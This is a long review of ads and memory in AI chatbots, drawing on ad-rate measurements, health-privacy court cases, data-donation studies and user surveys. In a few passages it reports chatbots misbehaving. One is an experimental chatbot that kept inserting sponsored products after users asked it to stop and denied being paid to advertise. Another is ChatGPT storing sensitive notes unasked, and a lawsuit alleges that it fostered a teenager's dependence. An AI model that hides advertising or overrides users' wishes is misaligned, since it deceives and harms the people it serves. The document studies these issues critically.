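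A good replication would need many conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) shows how to produce them. It used a language model to play 30 kinds of user, each combining a vulnerability with an intention. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. For gambling, researchers could keep the disclosure the same and change only the number of betting messages around it. If the share of final answers containing tips rose from 10% with one such message to 60% with eight, dilution would be a good explanation. If it stayed at 60% throughout, the chatbot would be failing to treat the disclosure as a reason to stop.

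Memory could make this better or worse. A saved note that the man is trying to stop betting might reach the model at the start of every chat, before he mentions odds. But the model might overlook the note if it is one line among fifty about his job, his diet and his football team.

### Counting ads in ChatGPT

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a much larger test, run by the marketing software firm SE Ranking. On 23 July 2026, the firm collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, with about 2,500 in each of 20 subject groups. It found ads on 12,974 of the answers (25.94%). In the healthcare group, the figure was 28.69%, or roughly 700 answers.

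Ads on health prompts do not show a breach of OpenAI's placement rule, because a commercial prompt about health need not be sensitive. For example, someone comparing electric toothbrushes has not disclosed an illness. Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them described a serious condition. The News & Politics group had ads on 28.76% of prompts because many of them were also commercial, asking about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions.

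The ad rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. WIRED's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions* found ads on about one in five questions that opened a new conversation in March 2026. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, from another marketing firm, reports 72% for prompts that resembled shopping searches, with phrases such as "where to buy". If SE Ranking's healthcare prompts had used such phrases, they would probably have produced far more ads under the same policy.

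SE Ranking also compared ChatGPT with Google's AI Mode, where it had found ads on only 2.64% of healthcare prompts. Search Engine Journal considers this a loose comparison because SE Ranking used different keywords for Google and collected those results 23 days earlier.

The firm sells a tool for tracking ads in ChatGPT and promotes it in the report, so it benefits if marketers think these ads are common and need watching. That is another reason to want the list of prompts, but it doesn't make the count wrong. Deda also reports that SE Ranking's own ChatGPT ads brought in very few sign-ups, which is unlikely to encourage marketers to advertise there.

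SE Ranking's other main result concerns relevance. The firm turned each prompt and ad into a string of numbers representing its meaning and compared them with a standard measure:

Cosine similarity = (p · a) ÷ (|p| × |a|)

Here p stands for the prompt's numbers and a for the ad's, and a higher result means the two are closer in meaning. The firm then shuffled the ads among the prompts to see how similar they would be by chance. For 14.35% of the ads, the real prompt was no closer than a random one. The share was 5% in healthcare but 54.2% in News & Politics, where one prompt about a newspaper subscription brought up an ad for a Texas electricity company.

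Deda suggests that ChatGPT matches ads to conversations too loosely, or that some ads have too few suitable conversations. Memory could also explain some off-topic ads, since OpenAI may use it to choose them. Suppose a woman who once mentioned her debts asks about trains and sees an ad for a loan. SE Ranking would count the ad as a mismatch, even though it matched her history. The firm doesn't say what history its accounts had, so we can't tell from its data whether memory led to any of the off-topic ads.

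Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, says that OpenAI chooses ads based on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. That may describe the European launch, for which OpenAI promised this, rather than the personalized ads it offers in the United States. Advertisers can't check this because OpenAI doesn't show them the conversations in which their ads appeared.

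### How to test ads in sensitive conversations

Some of the most worrying examples of ads in chatbots are hypothetical. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a free chatbot with personalized ads and suggested that someone who disclosed a gambling problem might receive casino promotions. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) illustrates the ads that a fictional user with symptoms of depression might see. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees actual ads on the free and low-cost plans. To test the placement rule itself, researchers would also have to control what the user says.

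Researchers could use adult American accounts on ChatGPT's Free plan and end every conversation with the same shopping question, such as which blender to buy. Before asking it, the user would describe a serious diagnosis at length in the first group of conversations, mention it in half a sentence in the second, and talk only about cooking in the third. The researchers would have to use the ChatGPT app, because the 810 simulated conversations about mental health ran through a service for developers that bypasses the app's memory and ads.

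The cooking group is necessary because most answers carry no ad anyway. If it received ads at SE Ranking's overall rate, 300 conversations would produce about 78. Finding none in 300 conversations about the diagnosis would then be good evidence that the rule works, though not that it never fails. A common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence:

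Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of conversations without an ad

For 300 independent conversations, that is 1%. The half-sentence group would show where OpenAI draws the line for passing references in practice.

Testing memory requires four groups of accounts. Two would have earlier chats about gambling debts and two would have earlier chats about gardening, and in each pair one group would have memory on and the other off. Ad personalization would stay on for all four. Every account would then ask for a cheap weekend away, and the researchers would count the loan ads:

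Memory effect = (debt − gardening, memory on) − (debt − gardening, memory off)

If loan ads appeared in 11% of answers after the debt chats and 4% after the gardening chats with memory on, the gap would be 7 percentage points. If the figures with memory off were 5% and 4%, the gap would be 1 point, and the effect would be the difference between the two gaps, or 6 points. The subtraction matters because old chats may still affect ads when memory is off. The researchers would also need to save the answers, because ChatGPT might mention the debts and the ad system might react to that mention.

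Researchers could use the same accounts to test whether a disclosure has less effect on ads as a chat goes on, as seemed to happen with betting tips. They would put 2, 10 or 30 harmless messages between the diagnosis and the question about blenders. A diagnosis in the second message may no longer seem central to the conversation by the thirtieth. If ads appeared only in the longest chats, the rule would have stopped protecting people after they moved on from talking about their illness.

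## Court cases, regulators' orders and internal documents

Researchers using a test account can see that a loan ad appeared, but not which stored fact led the system to choose it. Courts and regulators can find out by making the company hand over source code, customer records and internal research, and by questioning its staff under oath. The resulting documents carry different weight. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A settlement ends the dispute, usually with no admission of wrongdoing. A verdict or judgment is a finding, but a higher court may overturn it.

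### GoodRx and BetterHelp

GoodRx gives Americans coupons for prescription drugs. From at least October 2017, its privacy policy promised that it never gave advertisers information revealing a health condition. The US Department of Justice sued GoodRx in 2023 on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that information revealing health conditions had been reaching Facebook all along.

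GoodRx sent much of the information through a tracking pixel, a piece of Facebook's code that it had put on its website to report what visitors did. The pixel had standard names for routine actions, such as "Add to Wishlist", but websites could also create their own, and GoodRx created "Drug Name" and "Drug Category". When someone got a coupon for Lipitor, the pixel could send Facebook the words "Lipitor" and "high cholesterol", along with the quantity, the pharmacy and the person's zip code. In May 2019 GoodRx set the pixel to send names, email addresses and phone numbers as well.

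In August 2019 GoodRx also grouped customers by the medicine they had bought, labelled each group with the medicine's name, and uploaded the customers' contact details to Facebook so that Facebook could find their profiles. GoodRx then showed them health-related ads. Because GoodRx had built these audiences itself, Meta's later removal of "Chemotherapy" from its targeting menu would not have stopped the ads.

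An outsider can observe a tracking pixel by inspecting a browser's traffic, and a consumer watchdog made GoodRx's data sharing public in February 2020. But one company sent the customer lists directly to the other, so no test account could have detected them.

GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in a settlement. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) permanently bans the company from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising. According to the FTC, GoodRx must also get users' consent before sharing health data for other purposes, and must tell the companies that received the data to delete it.

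The GoodRx order's definitions matter more for assistants than the penalty. "Health information" includes information "derived or extrapolated" from a person's activities that leads to the conclusion that they have a condition or take a drug. OpenAI's promise not to target ads with synced health records has no such wording. The order also permits contextual ads, but only if GoodRx doesn't use the person's information to build a profile or to change what they see after the current visit. That condition would be hard for an assistant with memory to meet, since memory is meant to change later conversations. The order binds only GoodRx, but a regulator could reuse the wording.

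GoodRx said it disagreed with the allegations, admitted no wrongdoing and had settled to avoid a long lawsuit, according to Popular Science's *GoodRx fined $1.5 million for allegedly selling users’ health data*. It called the matter an old issue it had dealt with almost three years earlier.

The FTC brought similar charges against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. It alleged that BetterHelp had given Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest its users' email addresses and information from a health questionnaire, after promising to use such data only for limited purposes. The Blaze reported that the data included nearly 2 million email addresses and 1.5 million answers to a question about previous therapy. An otherwise harmless email address suggests that its owner has sought help when it appears on a counselling service's customer list.

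BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds. The final order of July 2023 bans it from sharing health data for advertising. The order also bans it from sharing personal information with certain companies to show ads to earlier visitors, as the FTC explained when it proposed the order. This second ban applies even if BetterHelp shares only an email address. BetterHelp told Fortune (2023) that the settlement was no admission of wrongdoing and that its conduct was standard for the industry, which, if true, means the problem extended well beyond two companies.

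### The Flo verdict against Meta

Unlike those two cases, a lawsuit by users of Flo, a period-tracking app, produced a finding about the platform that received the data. *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out the trial evidence in detail. The app contained a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that Meta supplied to app makers. For the plaintiffs, Serge Egelman, a privacy researcher at Berkeley, tested old versions of the app, captured the data they sent, and read the source code that Flo had to hand over.

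Every new user had to complete a survey. When she tapped "Next", this happened within microseconds:

1. Flo's code turned the question into an event name and her answer into a value, such as "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" and "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT".
2. It passed both to a function that called Meta's code.
3. Meta's code recorded them and added identifiers for her device, which could link the answer to a Facebook profile.
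4. It sent everything to Meta's servers, whether or not she had a Facebook account.

Flo withheld the answers to some questions from Meta. If a woman entered the date of her last period, Meta received only the word "known". But at the end of the survey Flo calculated where she was in her cycle, and Meta's code sent Meta the result, for example as day 16, "after fertility window". Anyone who knew it was day 16 could count back to roughly when her period had started, so withholding the date achieved little.

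On 1 August 2025 the jury unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded these communications without consent, in breach of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The plaintiffs presented evidence that Meta wanted the data for advertising, but the verdict concerns how Meta obtained the data and does not establish that any particular woman saw a different ad because of her answers.

Meta replied that the claims were false and that it did not want health information, "which is why our terms prohibit developers from sending any", according to Dataconomy. The terms did forbid it but could not prevent it, because Meta's code let app makers name events as they liked and sent Meta whatever they entered, including "GET_PREGNANT".

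The plaintiffs' claim against Meta succeeded under an unexpected law, one against eavesdropping. They had also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality act, but that claim would probably have failed. The judge saw "an insurmountable problem" because the evidence did not fit the act's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on the point.

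In September 2025 Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict. Grande (2025), in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*, reported that Meta was preparing an appeal. The users asked for $5,000 each. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) gives their lawyer's estimate of up to 1.6 million claimants, which would come to $8 billion. Digital Health's *Meta found liable for using period-tracking data from Flo Health* (2025) traces another circulated figure, $190 billion, to a report of 38 million women in the class. The claim against Meta can't include 38 million women, because it covers only Californian users and California has about 39 million inhabitants.

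Google, Flo and the analytics firm Flurry settled for a combined $59.5 million. The hearing on those settlements is scheduled for 29 October 2026, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. Flo said its settlement included no admission of wrongdoing and that the trial had shown the lack of evidence against it.

### A gambler's profile at Sky Betting

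In gambling, the most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from the case of a British man whom the courts call RTM. He gambled compulsively with Sky Betting and Gaming and had recovered by early 2019. SBC News' *Sky Betting & Gaming to consider appeal against data breach ruling* (2025) reports losses of more than £45,000 over ten years. He first used his legal right to request his own data. His lawyers, quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*, said the lawsuit that followed produced far more than those requests had.

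The company kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously. It sent RTM more than 1,300 marketing emails, The Guardian reports. The company's marketing models rated him a "high-value" customer. A separate safeguard was supposed to stop marketing to people at high risk, but it never stopped the marketing to him. The High Court judge found that the safeguard's financial triggers were set too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

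Suppose the safeguard acts when someone loses £5,000 in a month. It would miss a man who earns £2,000 and loses all of it, but catch a banker who loses £5,000 from a salary of £40,000. A trigger based on the share of income lost would catch the first man, but the company would have to know what he earns. An outside tester could have counted the emails without learning that the safeguard existed or why it failed. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be the ones most at risk.

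The legal dispute was mainly about consent. RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017, opted in to marketing that July according to the company's records, and clicked through new privacy terms in April 2018. In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that this was not enough. She considered his state of mind and how freely he could choose, and found that his gambling had compromised his decisions about anything connected with it. She therefore ruled that the company had used his data unlawfully.

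The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, allowing the company's appeal on all five grounds. Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the person did something to signify agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the person was thinking. The company and Britain's data regulator had both accepted that a customer's addiction might matter if the company knew of it. The court rejected even this, partly because businesses could not tell in advance whose consent was valid.

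It also corrected a point about the company's use of cookies. The company had used them for ads on other websites, but there was no evidence that it used them for the emails and calls RTM complained about. It built his profile mainly from his own transactions, so a rule against tracking people across the web would have left the profile nearly intact. Similarly, an assistant can learn about a gambling problem from its own conversations.

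The case continues. RTM claims that the company used his data unfairly, kept too much of it and used it for purposes it had not made clear. He also argues that betting records that reveal an addiction are special-category data. If a court agreed, it would matter much less that Article 9 does not mention gambling.

Lord Justice Warby suggested two ways in which the law might still protect a vulnerable person. If someone tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his consent might not count as "unambiguous". Using his data might also be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was overpowering his will. These remarks did not decide the case, but they apply more readily to chatbots than to bookmakers. RTM's bookmaker could say it had seen only his bets, but a chatbot company could not say the same if a man had told its assistant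 that he had lost his savings and wanted to stop. Sky Betting's lawyers had also conceded that a gambling company could not rely on its "legitimate interests", the usual legal alternative to consent, to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler.

After the first ruling, the company said it never shares data with outside companies for their own marketing. Regulators had already fined it £1.17 million in 2022 for sending promotional emails to customers who had excluded themselves from gambling or opted out of marketing (Insurance Journal, 2025). In 2024 the data regulator had also reprimanded the company for using advertising cookies without consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

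### Self-harm, eating disorders and Meta's own research

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, had records of her activity, which a test account could not have supplied. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100, or 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. These figures do not include posts she only looked at. Pinterest had also sent her emails suggesting content, including one headed "10 depression pins you might like", which a rule covering only the feed would not have stopped.

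The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her some of this content without her asking for it. A British inquest can make findings about how someone died, but it cannot decide whether a company is legally liable. Pinterest's representative admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Meta's representative, Elizabeth Lagone, apologised for posts that had broken Instagram's rules but defended others as safe, saying that people should be able to express their feelings.

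Meta has tried to measure something close to how common such feeds are, which one child's records cannot show. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, and then had people review the posts that Instagram had shown the teenagers over three months. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of what the others saw.

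The company had evidence that vulnerable teenagers saw about three times as much of this material but, as its researchers acknowledged, no evidence that the posts caused the bad feelings. Teenagers who dislike their bodies may look at such posts for longer, which would lead the ranking system to show them more. A safeguard for these teenagers has to work whether or not the posts cause the bad feelings.

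The study also found that Meta's existing tools, which were built to detect rule-breaking posts, missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that might be unsuitable for teenagers. Even a sensible rule against recommending such posts can have almost no effect if the software can't recognise them. Outside tests show which posts got through, but not whether the classifier missed them or the ranking system recommended them after they were flagged.

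Meta said the research showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that it had since halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see on Instagram. It also said the detection figure was unsurprising, given what the tools were for.

A New Mexico jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. In August 2026 a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million and to take measures to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The verdict shows how internal research can become a liability for the company that commissioned it. That gives companies a reason to do less of it, which would leave regulators with fewer documents to demand.

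### Lawsuits over chatbots with memory

The best-known case about an assistant's memory concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, stored intimate details about him and helped make him dependent on the chatbot. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

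If that is right, OpenAI's tools recognised the material hundreds of times but the conversations continued, whereas the tools in Meta's study did not recognise it. Memory could have helped OpenAI treat the 377 warnings as one worsening crisis. The parents' argument is therefore stronger against how OpenAI used memory than against memory itself.

The family also counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, about six times as many as in Adam's. This is weaker evidence against the company than it appears, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also contains the word, and ChatGPT writes longer messages than most teenagers. To judge the company's role, a court would need to know whether Adam or ChatGPT raised the subject and what ChatGPT's replies encouraged.

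OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, plaintiffs in seven more California lawsuits against OpenAI listed persistent memory among the features that they say foster dependence. OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

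These lawsuits concern what an assistant says to someone it remembers, and do not address ads chosen from memories. An FTC inquiry comes closer to that issue. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Its questions included how the companies make money from engagement and how they use or share what people tell the chatbots. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

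Kaffee and Pistilli (2025), in *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let’s Learn from Social Media Mistakes*, want regulators to also ask whether ads built into a chatbot's replies amount to covert manipulation. They recommend open models that people can run on their own machines. This would keep what users confess away from ad systems, but there would also be no company that might notice 377 warnings.

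Lawsuits can also weaken users' control over their data. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until September. If a user deleted a chat about their debts during those months, OpenAI kept it, contrary to its ordinary policy.

### How representative the cases are

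Court cases are poor evidence of how often a rule fails, because they are brought when something has gone badly wrong or a lawyer thinks the claim could win. Someone who knew only the Flo case against Meta would also overestimate how well the law protects medical data, because a similar claim failed for legal reasons. While Meta was preparing for the Flo trial, a judge rejected a claim against the insurer Prudential over medical details that people had typed into a web form. According to Poritz (2025), in *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*, he ruled that Prudential could not have "read" the data while recording it, which the law required for the claim to succeed.

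The documents are also partial. Lawyers choose the ones that help their side, and a journalist may see one internal study without the related ones. Settlements end cases before anyone tests the allegations, as with GoodRx and BetterHelp. The housing settlement that produced Meta's Variance Reduction System is an exception because it required regular measurements afterwards.

But this evidence shows how a failure happened better than anything an outsider can collect. Egelman could identify the function that sent a woman's answer to Meta, and RTM's lawyers could show which threshold had kept the marketing going. Engineers can then look for the same faults in other systems.

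Delay is a more serious weakness. The Flo case covers data from November 2016 to February 2019, and the verdict came six and a half years after that period ended. RTM's case concerns events from 2017 to 2019 and is still unfinished. At the pace of the Flo case, a court would rule on ChatGPT's current kind of memory in the early 2030s, when it will probably no longer be in use.

### Another way in

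In the health cases, a rule covered one route for data to reach the ad system, but the data came by another. An assistant has a counterpart to each of those routes, and it has more routes for data than Facebook's code had. People connect their email and calendars to it, upload files, and link other apps.

| How the fact reached an ad system | How it could reach an assistant |
|---|---|
| GoodRx's event "Drug Category: high cholesterol" | A calendar entry reading "cholesterol clinic, 9.30" |
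| Flo's calculated cycle day | A memory that the assistant composed from several test results |
| A medicine's name in a web address | A medicine's name in the title of an uploaded file |
| A customer list labelled with a drug | An advertiser's customer list, uploaded to target ads in the chatbot |

Suppose the man who wants to stop betting connects his email and asks the assistant to find his train booking. The search also returns a gambling clinic's confirmation of his appointment on the same day. The assistant mentions the clash, which is useful, but it also saves a note that he attends the clinic on Thursdays. He never told the assistant about the clinic, and the information came from an ordinary email, so neither a rule against saving sensitive things people say in chat nor a promise about synced health records would apply.

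Unlike the women in the Flo case, who did not know that Meta was receiving their answers, the man connected his email on purpose. After the Court of Appeal's ruling in RTM's case, a British company could point to his click as an objective sign of agreement. But the agreement must also be specific. The Court of Appeal discussed an earlier case about a pro-Brexit group, Leave.EU, whose newsletter subscribers had agreed to receive information that it "felt might interest them". A tribunal held that this did not cover marketing for insurance. By the same reasoning, permission to search an inbox for a train ticket would probably not cover using a clinic's letter to choose ads. The man certainly can't consent for other people, such as a sister who has emailed him about her depression.

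A restriction that stays attached to a piece of information would work better than a separate rule for every source. The company would check information from any source when the assistant is about to store or use it, and would apply any restriction to notes and summaries made from it. The GoodRx order extends its restrictions to such material with the phrase "derived or extrapolated." Doing the same in software is harder because the check depends on a classifier, and Meta's study shows how badly a classifier can perform on material it was not designed to find.

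A company could test its own system by giving one invented diagnosis to four accounts, through a chat, an email, a PDF and a calendar entry, and then tracing each copy through its logs. An outsider could plant the same diagnosis but would see only the answers and the ads. The outsider would not detect a copy that had entered an advertising profile but had not yet affected an ad.

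## What users' donated records, surveys and interviews show

The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their own data, and some have shared their ChatGPT records with researchers, a practice called data donation. Unlike test accounts, these records show what an assistant saved about real people, but not how an ad system used it. Surveys and interviews show what users want from personalization, what they notice, and which controls they use.

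### What ChatGPT wrote down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 80 regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations. Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, the record contained a call to an internal tool named "bio", so the researchers could find each memory and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

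They then searched those messages for words such as "remember" and "store", and found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked. The search words they list are English and most of the donors lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests, but probably not enough to change the result.

The researchers had GPT-4o label each note using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 7% of the notes, or about 144, as containing special-category data, and most of these concerned health. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants, which probably means about 23 of the 65 people with notes.

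OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details unless users asked. Even if all 84 requested notes had been sensitive, ChatGPT would still have saved about 60 sensitive notes without being asked, so the steering clearly failed at times. The study can't show how often it succeeded, because it counted only the notes ChatGPT saved, not the sensitive remarks it left unsaved.

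The labels are uncertain too. Two of the researchers checked 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but the model's labels matched theirs 74% of the time on average. These figures combine special-category data with personal data in general, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of the 7% figure for special-category data. Even when overall agreement is high, many of the flags for a rare category can be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes are truly sensitive, and a model finds 40 of them but wrongly flags 30 others. It would flag 7% of the notes and label 96% correctly, yet 30 of its 70 flags would be wrong.

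A larger but quicker analysis comes from Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, whose donors included people in India, Brazil and Pakistan.

| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| People with saved notes | 65 | 766 |
| Notes | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | 99.4% |
| Sensitive group reported | Special-category data | "Highly sensitive" information |
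| Share of notes in that group | 7% | 0.7% |
| Share of people with such a note | 54% | 6% |
| Labelled by | GPT-4o, with 100 notes checked by hand | GPT-5, with spot checks |

The 7% and the 0.7% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 7% covers special-category data, such as a note that someone has asthma or goes to church. Garimella's 0.7% covers passwords, detailed medical records, and signs of a mental health crisis, addiction, domestic violence or financial distress. It would probably leave out the notes about asthma and church, but it isn't just a subset of the 7%, because a password or a mortgage debt is not special-category data. Garimella also used a model to look for special-category data, but the post gives no total for it, so the two studies can't be compared directly on that.

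Among the rare notes, Garimella found lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, and a database username and password that a student had pasted in while asking for help with homework. About 65% of all the notes recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours, and warns that some results may be wrong.

More than a quarter of the users (205 of 766) had notes containing identifying information about other people, such as children's names and ages or an ex-partner's behaviour. The people described have no way of knowing that the notes exist, and a setting in the user's account does not help them. Only the company can protect them, for instance by not using information about third parties to select ads.

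### Who donates, and how old the records are

People with the most sensitive information may be the least willing to donate. In a survey described below, only 78 of 238 ChatGPT users with saved memories agreed to share them with researchers, who suspected that the memories they did not receive were more sensitive. If so, donation studies understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT stores. Choosing heavy users has the opposite effect. Dash's donors had about 32 notes each and Garimella's about 16, so each of Dash's donors had more chances to have a sensitive one.

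Neither study dates its notes, but the notes can't be older than 2024, when OpenAI introduced saved memories. Both studies examine only these separate notes, not the past conversations and composed profiles that ChatGPT now also uses. OpenAI may also have improved its filtering of sensitive details since the notes were written. A new donation study would need to collect the profiles as well as the notes.

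### What people want personalized

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, asked 1,200 Americans in April and May 2025 whether a chatbot should use what it knows about them to answer particular questions. They most often wanted personalization when asking what to make for dinner (66%) and least often when asking for help with computer code (21%). On average, they wanted it for 57% of travel questions, 41% of health questions and 31% of legal questions. A blanket ban on using health information would therefore frustrate many people, and unlimited use would go against many others' wishes.

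Letting users write their own rules doesn't easily solve this. When the researchers asked people for instructions a chatbot could follow, 22% wanted no personalization for work and 9% wanted it only for work. Many answers, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required", were too vague to apply.

The team then had 800 people paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and return the answers. On most of the subjects compared, the chatbots personalized more than people said they wanted. They also personalized badly on at least one sensitive subject. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. The researchers could not tell why it recommended the app to the other 58.

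These real accounts also reveal a weakness in tests that use simulated users. The revised version of *Personalization Double Binds* repeats an older method, in which the tester adds a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the question. GPT-4o mini then recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user. It recommended the film to only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black. A fact stated alongside the question can influence the answer far more than the same fact in an account's history, so a test of gambling disclosures should put them in earlier chats.

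### Forty cents for a memory file

The researchers also offered a random half of the ChatGPT participants an extra $0.40 to share their saved memories. Among participants with memories, 21% shared them without the bonus and 44% with it. Participants had to open their memories whether or not they shared them, so Wang and colleagues think those who declined did so because of privacy, not effort. They connect the result to the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give up sensitive data for very little.

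The experiment shows that a small reward can change whether someone shares sensitive data, which is a reason for caution about consent that a company obtains by offering free messages or a discount. It doesn't show that people value their memories at 40 cents, since 56% refused even with the bonus. Those who accepted were giving the data to university researchers for a study they had already joined, and might have refused a lender or a bookmaker.

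Seeing personalized answers had a larger effect. After learning about memory, 91% of the ChatGPT participants said they would keep using it. By the end of the study, after seeing the chatbot's answers, only 26% wanted to leave personalization on. Among Gemini users, whose answers could draw on their search history, the figure fell from 92% to 27%. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and no comparison group answered the same questions without seeing personalized answers. Still, most people changed their minds, so a choice made on a settings page before using the feature may not reflect what someone wants.

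### Ads on painful subjects

In *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* (Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 American adults rated how comfortable they were with ads on 28 topics, from bicycles to gambling websites and treatment for eating disorders. Comfort varied by degrees, with no clear line between sensitive and ordinary topics. On average, people were more comfortable when an ad was based on the page they were viewing rather than their past behaviour, but this made no difference for a group of especially sensitive topics. Greater relevance was associated with more comfort for some ads and less for others.

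OpenAI plans to start in Europe with ads based on the current conversation and not on memory. Most people would probably prefer these to personalized ads. But research by Schoenebeck and colleagues suggests that switching to contextual ads is not enough for the most painful subjects, and that OpenAI should keep ads out of those conversations.

Interviews show why a relevant ad can be unwelcome. For *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 people with histories of dieting, disordered eating or shame about their bodies. Most belonged to online groups for Intuitive Eating, an approach that rejects dieting and teaches people to respond to hunger and fullness. One woman believed she was still getting weight-loss ads because of what she had looked at ten years earlier, when she was 15. Others had begun following Intuitive Eating accounts and felt that the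 ad systems had treated this as an interest in diets.

The interviewees could not see how the systems had chosen the ads, so their explanations are guesses, but they knew the effects first-hand. Several said the ads made them more anxious about food or revived old insecurities. One thought she had started intermittent fasting through a quiz in an ad like those shown in the interviews. The researchers deliberately recruited in communities that already discussed the harm, so we can't tell from this sample how common such experiences are. In a survey by the British eating disorder charity Beat, reported in *Recovery in a disordered world*, 64% of 182 people with experience of eating disorders felt that harmful ads had targeted them personally.

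A chatbot's memory could repeat the mistake that the interviewees suspected. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has stopped counting calories and wants to eat without rules. The assistant's note may be accurate, but if an ad system reduces it to the topic "diet and nutrition", the system would treat a calorie-counting app as a relevant advertiser, which is the opposite of what she wants. A rule for restricted categories should therefore block the whole subject unless the system can reliably distinguish someone seeking a diet from someone trying to give one up.

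### Noticing an ad inside an answer

ChatGPT places its ads below the answer and labels them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a less visible kind, in which the chatbot mentions products within its answers. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests, picked a product from a list and mentioned it wherever it was remotely relevant. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a "Sponsored" label in the corner of the screen.

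About half of the people shown the label did not notice it. Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the advertised links were sources that made the answer more credible. People rated GPT-4o's answers with ads as more helpful and credible than those without.

Of the people who noticed the ads, roughly 18 typed something about them to the chatbot, such as asking it to stop, while only three or four clicked on the label. GPT-4o tended to comply with these requests, but the older GPT-3.5 often kept inserting products. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

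The experiment put an ad in nearly every suitable answer, which is probably more than a company would risk, and used a small label that ChatGPT's current format does not use. A more prominent notice may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied persuasion on policy issues rather than ads, 79% of participants remembered a notice shown before the chat saying that the chatbot intended to persuade them. But memory is an imperfect measure, because 30% of people in the group with no label claimed to remember one saying they were talking to an AI.

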